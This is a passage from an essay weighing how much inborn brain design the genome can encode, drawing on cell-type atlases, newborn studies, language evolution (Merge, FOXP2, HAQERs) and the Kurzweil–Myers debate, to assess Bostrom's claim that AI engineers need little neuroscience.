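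The human samples gave 151 clusters and the chimpanzee samples 109, but the team had sampled the human tissue more thoroughly and warned that this could explain the difference. As Lancaster also reports, the proportions and layers of cell types hardly differ among great apes. Only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans.

Neurons nevertheless changed faster on the human line than on the others. Chimpanzee neurons resemble gorilla neurons more than human ones in gene activity, although chimpanzees are more closely related to humans. Many of the genes with human-specific activity affect synapses, and 15 to 40 per cent of them lie near human accelerated regions or near DNA that only humans have lost. These changes could alter how human neurons connect and how readily those connections change during learning.

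Even so, the changes take little space to describe. If each of 300 genes became more active, became less active or stayed the same in each of 24 subclasses, a table of the results would take about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. The table would record only the changes in gene activity, not the resulting wiring, but its small size is consistent with a rapid enlargement of the cortex that reused existing cell types.

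### Byrnes's division of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that nearly all inborn content lies outside the cortex. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part consists of the cortex, the cerebellum, the hippocampus, much of the amygdala, and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions. Together, these make up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume.

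The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, temperature and hormones, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. It produces evolved reactions and sends training signals to the rest of the brain. In mice, for example, one brainstem circuit detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

Byrnes defines a structure that "learns from scratch" as one whose signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would. He compares the cortex to a memory system, which is very useful to an adult but has nothing to recall until the animal has stored something.

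Even on this hypothesis, the cortex is not a blank slate, because it inherits learning rules, rules for producing output, large-scale wiring between areas, and settings that can change with age. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts there are that many. His hypothesis therefore limits the content of the cortex before learning, but not how much genetic information is needed to build it.

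An animal can also learn a behaviour that is, in effect, inborn. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits a standard for a good song but no instructions for producing one. By trial and error, its learning circuits find movements that meet the standard, and every bird of the species ends up with a similar song. Real songbirds copy a tutor, but they also have internal training signals. In an essay on Byrnes's work for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes dopamine neurons whose activity depends on whether a note came closer to the tutor's song. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

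The hypothesis has to explain how fixed reactions become connected to ideas that evolution could not foresee. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer with the example of spiders. A small dark object that moves quickly towards the body sets off an inborn flinch. Other circuits learn to predict the flinch from whatever is active in the cortex just before it. If cortical neurons that represent spiders are often active at that moment, they become part of the prediction, and eventually the word "spider" can cause unease. The genome only has to specify the trigger and a circuit that learns to predict the flinch, not which neurons will come to represent spiders.

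One of Byrnes's arguments that the cortex and cerebellum start out useless concerns granule cells, small neurons that mix incoming signals. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks chance determines which nearby inputs each granule cell receives, and notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If this wiring differs between individuals, evolution cannot preset useful connections in the next layer, so that layer has to learn them.

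The argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the neocortex. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that neighbouring cells in layer 4 of a cortical map carry similar signals, so evolution could preset the next layer even if the exact connections were random. The commenter added that the connections from layer 4 are not random, and that visual neurons respond selectively to edges even when researchers have kept an animal's eyelids closed.

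Byrnes allows for learning before birth, perhaps from spontaneous waves in the retina, but wiring that arises this way is still innate in the sense used here. His claim that the cortex is useless at the start may therefore be true of an early embryo but false of a newborn. Edges are also found throughout the visible world, so being prepared for them would not give the cortex knowledge of a particular subject, such as faces.

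Psychologists who believe in many evolved mental modules, such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would probably reject Byrnes's account of the cortex. Zador's examples of inborn skill, such as newborn colts that walk, are easier to reconcile with his account because they do not show whether the inborn circuits are in the cortex or the brainstem.

### The variety of cells below the cortex

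Marblestone argues that counts of cell types show where most of the genome's information is used. A general learning network can repeat one design many times. A reflex needs particular neurons to connect without learning, and the genome most likely arranges this by giving those neurons distinctive surface molecules, which makes them a distinct type. If most inborn content is in the steering part of the brain, most cell types should be there too.

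The two large mouse atlases of 2023 agree with this prediction. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, identified 4,998 clusters of cells, 97 per cent of them neuronal. The midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the lower brainstem. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. The main groups of neurons were as follows.

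| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, including the hippocampus and smell areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby structures | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and a small neighbouring structure | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
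| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The group that includes the striatum shares some clusters with the group that includes the hypothalamus, so the rows add up to more than the number of neuron types. Still, the midbrain and hindbrain account for nearly half of all clusters, although the cortex is several times larger than either.

Human data suggest the same but are harder to compare. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (2025) sorts cells from the hypothalamus, which weighs a few grams, into 452 clusters at its finest level. This is more than three times the number in any single cortical area that Jorstad, Close and colleagues sampled. Both counts include supporting cells, but the teams sorted cells by different methods.

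The number of clusters depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the cells. The same mouse cells form 338 subclasses at one level and 5,322 clusters at another. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)* describes an atlas of more than 3.3 million human brain cells with 31 groups at its top level. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true types. Their method also tends to destroy large neurons, so they sorted the midbrain and hindbrain more finely than other regions to compensate. The counts there could therefore be too high or too low.

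Marblestone describes the cells below the cortex as more numerous and more diverse, but the mouse atlas supports only the claim that they are more numerous. Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from one another in fewer genes than clusters in the cortex do. Many of them could be small variations of a shared design, which take less information to describe than unrelated designs. A single cortical area also contains more cell types than many of the small nuclei below it.

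A new cell type may need little new genetic information, because cells get their identity from combinations of genes. Langlieb and colleagues needed a median of only three genes to distinguish a cluster from all the others. But a count of types may understate the information needed for wiring. A table of which types connect to which has an entry for every pair, so five times as many types means 25 times as many entries. Similar types probably follow similar rules, which would shorten the table, but nobody knows by how much.

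Many of these cells have little to do with intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem control breathing, digestion, body temperature and mating, and an elaborate circuit for salt balance would add to the count without helping the cortex learn about the world. The atlases make it plausible that evolution put a lot of detailed design below the cortex, but they do not measure that design in bits or show how much of it guides learning.

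The boundary between the two parts is also less clear in the atlas than in Byrnes's scheme. Byrnes assigns the striatum-like region of the amygdala to the learning part, but it has neurons very similar to those at the front of the hypothalamus. This is a reason to expect some inborn reactions in that region of the amygdala as well, though it does not prove that the similar neurons do similar work.

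### Newborn behaviour

If the cortex has no useful content at first, other structures must produce any skills a newborn has without learning them. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that this is true of movement. According to Byrnes, they hold that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. They think psychologists have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

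Their argument is about the control of movement, so it does not rule out inborn content in the sensory cortex. Such content could affect behaviour through the brainstem or might have no effect until later.

Newborn behaviour is difficult to interpret. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. To do this, a baby would have to match the sight of someone else's tongue to the feeling of its own, which would take substantial inborn knowledge. But babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the gesture may be a general response to anything interesting. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that they did not reliably imitate any of the gestures tested. Meltzoff and others disputed the study's methods.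 The behaviour is poor evidence of inborn knowledge as long as arousal can explain it.

Researchers in the core-knowledge tradition, led by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, argue that infants begin with a few systems for understanding things like objects and numbers. In a well-known experiment by Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two, as if they had expected two. But Byrnes points out that even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and at that rate a five-month-old has had nearly seven million.

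Tests on newborns avoid most of this problem. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) played babies about two days old strings of syllables in which each sound was repeated either 4 or 12 times. The babies looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. They could hardly have learned to make this match from seeing and hearing groups of things together, so the result is good evidence of an inborn sense of approximate number, though it does not show which part of the brain is responsible.

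The evidence for inborn knowledge of objects is weaker. When a rod moves behind a block that hides its middle, four-month-olds behave as if they perceive one rod, but newborns tested by Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) behaved as if they perceived two separate pieces. The ability might mature without learning, or it might come from a few months of watching things move.

Newborns also turn their eyes and heads further to follow a simple pattern arranged like a face than a scrambled one. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a structure below the cortex directs the baby's gaze towards anything with roughly the layout of a face, and that the cortex then learns about faces from what the baby looks at. The best candidate for this structure is the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain with its own map of the visual field. An inborn preference for two dark spots above a third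 takes very little information to specify, yet it would supply the cortex with thousands of examples of real faces.

This fits the finding that monkeys raised without seeing faces failed to develop normal face patches. But the cortex may be involved from birth. Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old and found responses to face-like patterns that seemed to come partly from the cortex. Those responses could reflect inborn wiring, signals from brain regions below the cortex, or a few days of experience.

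Studies of newborns make it very likely that some content is inborn, at least for faces and approximate number, and such content is not necessarily unique to humans. Rosa Rugani and colleagues reported in 2009 that chicks a few days old could keep track of small numbers of objects as the experimenters moved them between two screens. Birds have no layered neocortex, and their ancestors separated from those of mammals more than 300 million years ago. If chicks and babies inherited a sense of number from a common ancestor, the few million years of human evolution do not limit how much information it contains.

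### Old instincts and a rapidly enlarged cortex

All vertebrates have a hypothalamus and a midbrain, so natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to shape them. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain mostly serve survival and have changed little, while the upper parts, including the cortex, have expanded and diversified faster. A primate whose cortex doubled in size would keep its old instincts. Its interest in faces, voices and play would guide learning in the larger cortex, without any new genetic information about what to learn.

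In the interview with Patel, Marblestone compares enlarging the cortex to adding layers to a neural network, where the code for eight layers is hardly longer than the code for three. Patel suggests that a bigger cortex became more worthwhile once human ancestors could learn from their elders. Marblestone agrees, and suspects that the cortex already had most of the necessary potential. On this view, the human line mainly gained more cortex and perhaps stronger social instincts that made use of it.

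A new instinct could also require little genetic information. Patel imagines the brain's reward functions as about a thousand lines of computer code. At 60 characters a line, that would be 60 kilobytes, about a thousandth of what the constrained part of the human genome can hold. Ten new lines would take 600 bytes, and even a limit of one bit per generation would allow ten kilobytes over two million years. But a few lines are enough only if they can use detectors that already exist. "Pay attention to voices" would be a much smaller change in an animal that already recognises voices than in one that doesn't.

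Bostrom thought dolphins might lack a simple drive, which he placed in the human cortex. The drive could instead come from a change in the training signals that reach the cortex from below. No one has shown that such a change happened, and the comparison of five primates would not have detected it because it covered only one region of cortex.

Byrnes's division makes Bostrom's claim about the neocortex more plausible, because it explains how a cortex with little inborn content could still reliably learn what an animal needs to know. But it also makes the claim less informative about the brain as a whole. A great deal of hardwiring could lie in the tenth of the brain that Bostrom called more primitive and that Hawkins sets aside, and the cortex could depend on it throughout childhood. The short history of the enlarged cortex cannot show that this hardwiring is simple, though whether engineers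 would have to copy it is a separate question.

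## Language as a test of the argument

Language is a harder case for Bostrom's argument than the sense of number, which babies may share with chicks, because no other living species has language. Any inborn structure that language needs beyond what apes have must have evolved since the split from chimpanzees, and perhaps long after it.

Many linguists have also held that language needs a lot of inborn structure. Young children have a good grasp of grammar, even though it is intricate. For example, *he* can mean John in "John said he won", but not in "He said John won". Since the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that hold for all human languages. Such a grammar would be a clear example of content-specific wiring.

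Researchers disagree about how much time language had to evolve, and those who think it had little time have drawn opposite conclusions about what is inborn.

### Merge and a single recent event

*How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall et al., 2014), which Chomsky co-wrote, reduces the new inborn ability behind language to one operation, called Merge. Merge combines two elements into a set. From *the* and *apples* it makes {the, apples}, and because it can work on its own results, it can then make {ate, {the, apples}}. Repeating this lets a speaker nest phrases inside phrases without limit. Merge can also combine a set with something already inside it. From {boys, {eat, what}} it makes {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. People normally pronounce only the first *what*, as in "Guess what boys eat", but understand it as the thing eaten.

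The evidence for a recent origin is archaeological. Anatomically modern humans appeared about 200,000 years ago, and the oldest objects that Bolhuis and colleagues accept as symbolic are pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old. They infer that language arose in "a single, rapid, emergent event" and that there was too little time for large-scale evolutionary change. They admit that this view of grammar is far from established.

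Like Bostrom, Bolhuis and colleagues infer from the short time available that evolution added little. But they conclude that humans have an inborn faculty for language, while Bostrom argued that humans have little inborn content. The two conclusions are compatible if Merge is as small an addition as Bolhuis and colleagues infer. However, they list two other things that were missing before language: the word-like concepts that Merge combines, and a way to turn the results into speech or signs. They do not estimate how much genetic change these required.

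The date is also uncertain, because beads show only that people used symbols by then. Lieberman (2015) replied in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* that language evolved over millions of years from older abilities. Children of any ancestry can learn any language, which shows that the ability was in place before human populations separated. Bolhuis and colleagues take this as a sign of recent origin, but a much older trait would also have been in place by then.

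### Worden's probability calculation

Worden argues that a single event could not have produced enough new design. The breeding population at the time was about 10,000, or roughly 2¹³ people. He supposes that Merge needed 24 bits of new design, which a random change would get right once in 2²⁴ attempts. The chance of its appearing in somebody is then

2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹,

or about one in 2,000. He says one can safely dismiss any account that requires an event with a probability below one in a billion, and he rejects the single-event account.

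The calculation does not support this. One in 2,000 is about 500,000 times as likely as Worden's threshold of one in a billion, and the design would need at least 43 bits to fall below that threshold. He also counts only one generation. A period of 100,000 years contains about 4,000 generations, and if each had a fresh chance, we would expect the event to happen about twice. Worden adds that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for such an important operation, but Bolhuis and colleagues do propose a small change, which they call relatively minor.

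Counting mutations would be more realistic, since children inherit nearly all of their DNA unchanged from their parents rather than drawing a new design at random. At an error rate of one in 100 million, a given letter would change about 0.8 times in 4,000 generations among 10,000 people, each with two copies. The chance that two particular letters would change together in one copy over the same period is only about one in 100 million. A single event is therefore plausible if one mutation was enough, however many bits it takes to describe the resulting behaviour. Worden's own example of the mole supports this, since one genetic switch could bring back a whole eye.

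A similar calculation is a much stronger argument against a rich universal grammar. Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, suppose that the grammar would fill one page of text, or more than 2,500 bits. Without selection, the chance of that grammar arising in any one person would be below 2⁻²⁵⁰⁰, which is negligible even across everyone who has ever lived. An accident could therefore have produced a few dozen bits of new design, but not a page. Christiansen and Chater add that if a small change was enough, older and more general abilities must explain most of the structure of language.

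### Whether one operation needs one mutation

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Chomsky argued that Merge came from a small rewiring of the brain, since no series of small steps could lead to an unlimited number of sentences. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this the "no half-Merge" fallacy. An operation that is simple to define may need complicated machinery in the brain, to which many genes may contribute. They point out that half-counting is also hard to imagine, but nobody concludes that counting came from one mutation.

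Martins and Boeckx also suggest that Merge could have evolved in two steps. People might first have combined separate elements, as in {the, book}, and only later gained the ability to reuse an element from inside a set. They associate the second ability with sentences in which the links between words cross, as in Swiss German, because such sentences require more memory.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, agree that a simple definition does not imply a single evolutionary step, and that many steps came before Merge. But they reject this two-step history because Merge only forms a set of two things, while each proposed stage adds a condition about where those things come from. The proposal therefore starts with more complicated operations and still needs another step to reach the simple one. They also note that even "Where are you going?" reuses elements from inside a set, although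 its links do not cross.

This answers the two-step proposal well, but not the general objection. Once Berwick and Chomsky accept that formal simplicity does not determine the number of steps, their case for a single step depends on the lack of a better alternative and the shortage of time.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument from time. They accepted a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population of no more than about 15,000. They found that a beneficial mutation could spread through the population in that time. By their formula, a mutation that doubled its carriers' number of offspring would have about a 49 per cent chance of taking over. Mutations with smaller benefits succeed less often, but many of them can spread at once.

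The difficulty is that such a large mutation is unlikely to occur in the first place. de Boer and colleagues assumed that the benefits of favourable mutations follow the distribution

*p*(*s*) = 30*e*^(−30*s*),

where *s* is the proportional gain in offspring. About one favourable mutation in 20 then gives a gain of more than 10 per cent, but only one in ten trillion doubles the number of offspring. In their simulations, a total gain of that size came from several mutations, nearly always including some worth 10 to 40 per cent.

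The value of 30 comes from a few measurements in viruses, so the estimate for mutations with very large effects extrapolates far beyond the data. The result also depends on the assumption that Merge doubled the number of offspring. A single mutation that increased offspring by 10 per cent would not be unusual in this model. The simulations show that a short time does not favour one mutation over several, but they do not rule out a single mutation with a moderate benefit.

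### Time for a complex adaptation

Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that natural selection had enough time to build a complex universal grammar. It had 3.5 to 5 million years if early australopithecines were the first to talk, and still several hundred thousand years if early *Homo sapiens* was the first. They cited a calculation by J. B. S. Haldane in which a variant that gives 1 per cent more offspring spreads from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of a population in just over 4,000 generations. That is about 100,000 years for humans, and many variants can spread at the same time.

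They also estimated that humans and chimpanzees differ at 40 million DNA letters, which could store 10 megabytes, and thought a universal grammar would easily fit in that space. The 10-megabyte figure overstates the usable information, because most of the differences probably do nothing. The candidate changes on the human line store at most 34 kilobytes on the stricter measure, but that could still hold about a hundred grammars of the one-page size that Christiansen and Chater imagine.

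Gradual evolution also requires that partial grammars be useful. Pinker and Bloom point to pidgins, telegrams and headlines, which communicate well without full grammar. Listeners can even understand "skid crash hospital".

They describe a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan that shows how designs that seem useless until complete could evolve. Each simulated organism had a network of 20 connections that gave no benefit unless all 20 were right, which happens by chance about once in a million. Hinton and Nowlan then let genes fix some connections and leave others open to learning. If genes fix ten, about one organism in a thousand has those ten right, and it can learn the rest in roughly a thousand trials. Organisms with more correct connections at birth learn sooner and have more offspring, so selection gradually makes more of the network innate. Selection weakens once learning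 rarely fails, so some connections are still left to learning.

The simulation suggests how an all-or-nothing operation such as Merge could have become innate gradually, if early humans could already learn it with effort. No one knows whether they could. Pinker and Bloom themselves doubted that any general learning program could acquire a grammar, though language models have since weakened that doubt.

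### Older abilities and cultural evolution

Another possibility is that language needed little or no inborn grammar. *Human language evolution* (2021) proposes that Merge developed from the planning of movements, which also has smaller steps within larger ones. Language would then have needed less new design, but the resemblance between Merge and movement planning is weak evidence. Pinker and Bloom had already objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that almost any complex system has parts within parts.

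Christiansen and Chater argue that natural selection could not have built in arbitrary rules of grammar, because languages change too fast. A gene that helps children learn one convention becomes a handicap when the convention changes. Danish and Hindi developed from a common ancestor in less than 7,000 years, or 280 generations.

They support this with simulations of 100 individuals, each with 20 genes. Each gene favoured one of two versions of a grammatical rule or was neutral, and the half of the population that learned the language best survived to reproduce. Genes that favoured the language's rules took over when the language stayed the same, but neutral genes did better when it changed. The outcome was different if the genes also influenced the language, but when the language changed ten times as fast as the genes, that influence had to be very strong to make a difference.

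Christiansen and Chater conclude that languages adapted to the brain, since a language that children cannot learn will not survive. English speakers tend to put long phrases after short ones and Japanese speakers do the opposite, but each order reduces the load on memory, given the rest of the language's grammar. General limits on memory and thought may also explain many other rules that look arbitrary. If so, the fact that children learn grammar easily is not evidence that any of it is inborn.

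This agrees with Bostrom's conclusion but does not depend on a short timescale. Arbitrary conventions would change too quickly for genes to adapt to them, whether selection had 100,000 years or five million. The argument applies only to features that change. Combining words into phrases is useful in every language, and Christiansen and Chater accept that selection could favour useful features that all languages share. One reply to their article, listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, objects that nobody can rule out adaptations for language in advance and that the question needs evidence.

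A middle position is that humans have weak inborn biases that culture strengthens. If children find one kind of structure slightly easier to learn, it becomes more common over many generations of speakers. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* cites mathematical work showing that a strong bias then has no advantage over a weak one, so only weak biases need to evolve. A feature found in every language could therefore come from a small inborn preference.

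### FOXP2

Genetics offers a more direct way to look for inborn structure. Pinker and Bloom cited the linguist Myrna Gopnik's work on the KE family, some of whose members have an inherited language disorder. Gopnik thought the affected members had a specific problem with grammatical features such as tense and number, which suggested that a single gene might affect grammar alone.

Later research did not support this. Mueller, Murray and colleagues recount in *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* (2016) that the affected relatives also have trouble with vocabulary, with the sounds of speech and with mouth movements unrelated to speech. In 2001 geneticists traced the disorder to a change of one DNA letter in the gene FOXP2, which regulates the activity of many other genes. *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* reports that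 the altered protein binds less well to the DNA it should control.

The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids, and Neanderthals had both changes. One of them also arose in some carnivores and bats, according to the review *FOXP2*. *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* found the other in most ray-finned fishes, but in no other mammal. Mice with the human version of the protein differed from normal mice in learning and in the connections between the cortex and deeper structures, according to *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language*. This suggests that the changes affect how circuits learn or develop, rather than encoding grammatical rules.

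FOXP2 also explains little of the ordinary variation in language ability. Mueller and colleagues tested 13 common variants in 812 children and found no reliable association, in a sample large enough to detect most common variants that explained 2 per cent of the differences. The KE family shows that normal speech depends on FOXP2, but not that the gene contains a design for language, since damage to any necessary part can stop a system from working.

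### HAQERs and language ability

Researchers have since turned to many variants with small effects. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) studied HAQERs, the stretches of DNA that changed fastest on the early human line. They followed 350 children from kindergarten to fourth grade and used 17 tests to separate several language skills from non-verbal intelligence. For each child they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with cognitive performance in earlier research.

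Variants in HAQERs correlated at 0.23 with core language ability, which the team measured mainly by asking children to repeat sentences. Variants in the rest of the genome explained 3.7 per cent of the differences between children. Adding 1,763 variants in HAQERs raised this to 7.7 per cent, although HAQERs make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome. Variants in human accelerated regions showed no such association.

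The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample included only 350 children. A correlation of 0.23 in a sample of this size is compatible with true values from about 0.13 to 0.33, so HAQER variants taken alone might account for anything from 2 to 11 per cent of the differences. It is also uncertain whether the effect is specific to language. The association with non-verbal intelligence was smaller and not statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the published values suggests that the difference between the two associations could be due to chance.

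Larger samples gave some support. Among 29,266 people in SPARK, an autism research project, the HAQER score was weakly associated with being able to speak in short phrases or sentences. Among 5,625 children in another project, the score had a borderline significant association with recall of spoken words, but was not associated with reading or vocabulary. Casten and colleagues also found more language disorders in people with rare variants that restore the ancestral version of a letter in or near a HAQER. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the polygenic score.

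None of these results shows that HAQERs specify grammar. The team also linked HAQERs to brain development before birth and to head size, so the variants may affect language through growth. Differences between living people also cannot reveal an inborn mechanism that everyone shares.

HAQERs changed rapidly before the human and Neanderthal lines split, which Casten and colleagues date to about 600,000 years ago. Eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans had higher HAQER scores on average than modern humans, although scores based on living people may not be valid for other populations. If HAQERs contributed to language, part of its genetic basis is much older than the first beads, though a last step such as Merge could have come later.

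### How much each timescale allows

The table applies the limit of one bit per generation, one of the strictest in the debate, to each proposed period.

| Time available | Generations | Most that selection could add |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years, from modern anatomy to the beads of Bolhuis and colleagues | 4,000 | 500 bytes |
| 2 million years, as Worden proposes | 80,000 | 10 kilobytes |
| 3.5 to 5 million years, the longer estimate of Pinker and Bloom | 140,000–200,000 | 18–25 kilobytes |

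Even the shortest period allows 4,000 bits, more than the 2,500 in a one-page grammar. Selection would have had to use most of those bits for language, and Christiansen and Chater think most linguists would need more than a page. Still, a short period does not by itself rule out a universal grammar, and the higher limits that Hledík and colleagues derived make it even less of an obstacle. Even if the period was long, selection may not have added any grammar.

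Timing can rule out a long design that appeared all at once by accident. It cannot distinguish between Merge, a page of inborn rules and a general learner helped by culture, because all three are small enough to have evolved in the time available. The difference matters a great deal for Bostrom's purposes, because a page of inborn grammar would add very little to the genome but might be exactly what an engineer had to discover.

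## From little genetic information to little required neuroscience

How hard an inborn design is to discover, whether it is a page of grammar or a cortical circuit, depends on more than its length. Bostrom claimed that the cortex has little content-specific wiring and concluded that engineers need little neuroscience. He thereby confused the length of the written design with the number of attempts needed to find it without help, and with how much of the brain someone must understand to copy it.

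### Length, search and understanding

An encryption key can be short and still hard to find. A 128-bit key is only 16 bytes long, but a computer testing a billion billion keys per second would take about five trillion years on average to find the right one. Yet anyone who sees the key on its owner's screen can copy it in seconds without knowing how encryption works.

The search is slow because trying a wrong key reveals nothing about the right one. If each attempt revealed how many of the 128 bits were correct, a thief could change one bit at a time, keep the changes that raised the count, and finish within about 130 attempts. A blind search for one particular design of *n* bits takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average, while a search with feedback on every correct bit takes about *n*. The number of workable designs also matters. If one candidate in a thousand works, a blind search takes a thousand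 attempts on average, however long each candidate is.

### Kurzweil's million lines of code

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is simpler than many people think. The biologist P. Z. Myers quotes a press report of the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started with 800 million bytes for the whole genome, reduced this to about 50 million by compression, and assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain. This corresponds to about a million lines of code. According to the report, Terrence Sejnowski, Quartz's co-author, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

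Lossless compression cannot shrink a human genome to 50 million bytes, because most of its letters follow no pattern, even where they have no function. But the constrained letters take up about 63 megabytes, so that figure is the right order of magnitude for the functional part.

Myers took the million lines as a claim about how soon engineers could build a brain simulator, and he objected that the genome contains no readable plan of the brain. What a gene's product does depends on the surrounding cells and on what happened earlier in development. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids, whose sequence fits into about 100 bytes. RHEB activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, which helps control how cells multiply. Biologists learned this from experiments, not from the sequence. Myers therefore calls the genome the data and development the program. He added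 that nobody could yet predict how a protein folds. Programs such as AlphaFold have since become very good at this, but we can't infer everything a protein does in a growing brain from its shape.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from DNA. He had offered the genome as one of several reasons to think the design is fairly simple. Another reason, he said, was that a module with four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, and a more complex module recurs about a billion times in the cortex.

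In his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers accepted that the cortex is repetitive. But he argued that each pyramidal neuron, the most common type of excitatory cell there, has its own shape and connections, and that these differences matter even though the genome does not specify them. He also denied that the information in a seed limits the complexity of what grows from it. He argued that counting a processor's transistors does not show how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it.

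Myers's comparison with software supports Kurzweil more than Myers intended. Programmers write games and load them onto the processor from outside, so the games correspond to what a person learns. Bostrom's engineers would not have to write that part, because their system would learn it too. Interactions between cells differ from learning. If a process follows fixed rules from a fixed starting point, then describing the rules and the starting point also describes the result, however intricate it looks. Only chance and experience add information. The genome therefore limits the length of a description of the brain's inborn design, provided one also counts the egg cell and the laws of chemistry.

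But an engineer could hardly use that description, because producing a brain from it would require simulating the chemistry of billions of cells. The physicist Steve Hsu (2009) similarly argues in *Eric Baum* that the basic laws of matter fit on a sheet of paper but are not much use for designing a jet aeroplane. A useful program also has to run in a reasonable time. Software that set up the brain's circuits directly, without simulating cells, might need more than 25 megabytes because it could not rely on chemistry for part of the work, or less because it could omit the instructions for keeping cells alive. Kurzweil's figure is a fair estimate of the description's length, but Myers is right that it does not show how much effort engineering a brain would take.

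### Growth without a shortcut

Hiesinger gives the argument from development a more mathematical form. In the Brain Inspired interview, he uses the example of Rule 110, a procedure for drawing rows of black and white squares, which a child could carry out on squared paper. The colour of each new square depends on the square directly above it and on that square's two neighbours. Those three squares have eight possible colour combinations, so eight bits, one for each combination, specify the whole rule. Yet the pattern can keep growing without settling into repetition, and in the 1990s a coworker of Stephen Wolfram proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

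Hiesinger infers that no formula gives the thousandth row of Rule 110, and that one has to draw all the rows before it. He thinks that, likewise, someone with an apple seed's complete DNA could tell that it would become an apple tree only by comparing it with seeds whose outcome is already known. He acknowledges that some geneticists are more optimistic, and that Rule 110 is far too simple to model brain development.

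The proof shows only that no general method can answer every question about what such patterns will eventually do. It does not rule out a faster way to compute a particular row. The lack of a shortcut also matters only when the steps take a lot of computation. A laptop can draw a thousand rows of Rule 110 in a moment, but nobody can simulate nine months of human brain growth molecule by molecule.

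Hiesinger and his colleagues have tried adding growth to artificial networks. In the kind of simulation he describes, a genome of a few dozen genes goes through a few hundred steps of development to produce a network's connection strengths. The network attempts a task, the program mutates the genome more if the network did badly, and the cycle repeats. By his account, this takes orders of magnitude more computing than ordinary training and has never produced better results.

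Hiesinger sees no reason to do this for a single task such as recognising faces, but he suspects that general intelligence may require it. His example of what growth can achieve is the monarch butterfly, which weighs about half a gram and migrates thousands of kilometres. He thinks researchers are far from training a randomly connected network to do everything a butterfly can. According to Hiesinger, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber concludes the opposite from the genome's small size, that engineers can ignore the genome and rely on learning. The genome's small size does not by itself support either conclusion.

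Even if Hiesinger is right that engineers cannot read the brain's design off its DNA, they can examine brains that have already grown. His argument would block Bostrom's route only if the finished wiring were too intricate to copy and nothing simpler did the same job. Hiesinger's own field provides some evidence that exact details are not always essential. When researchers kill half the cells in part of a fly's visual system early in development, that part can still develop normally because the surviving cells fill the space.

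### Baum's estimate of evolution's search

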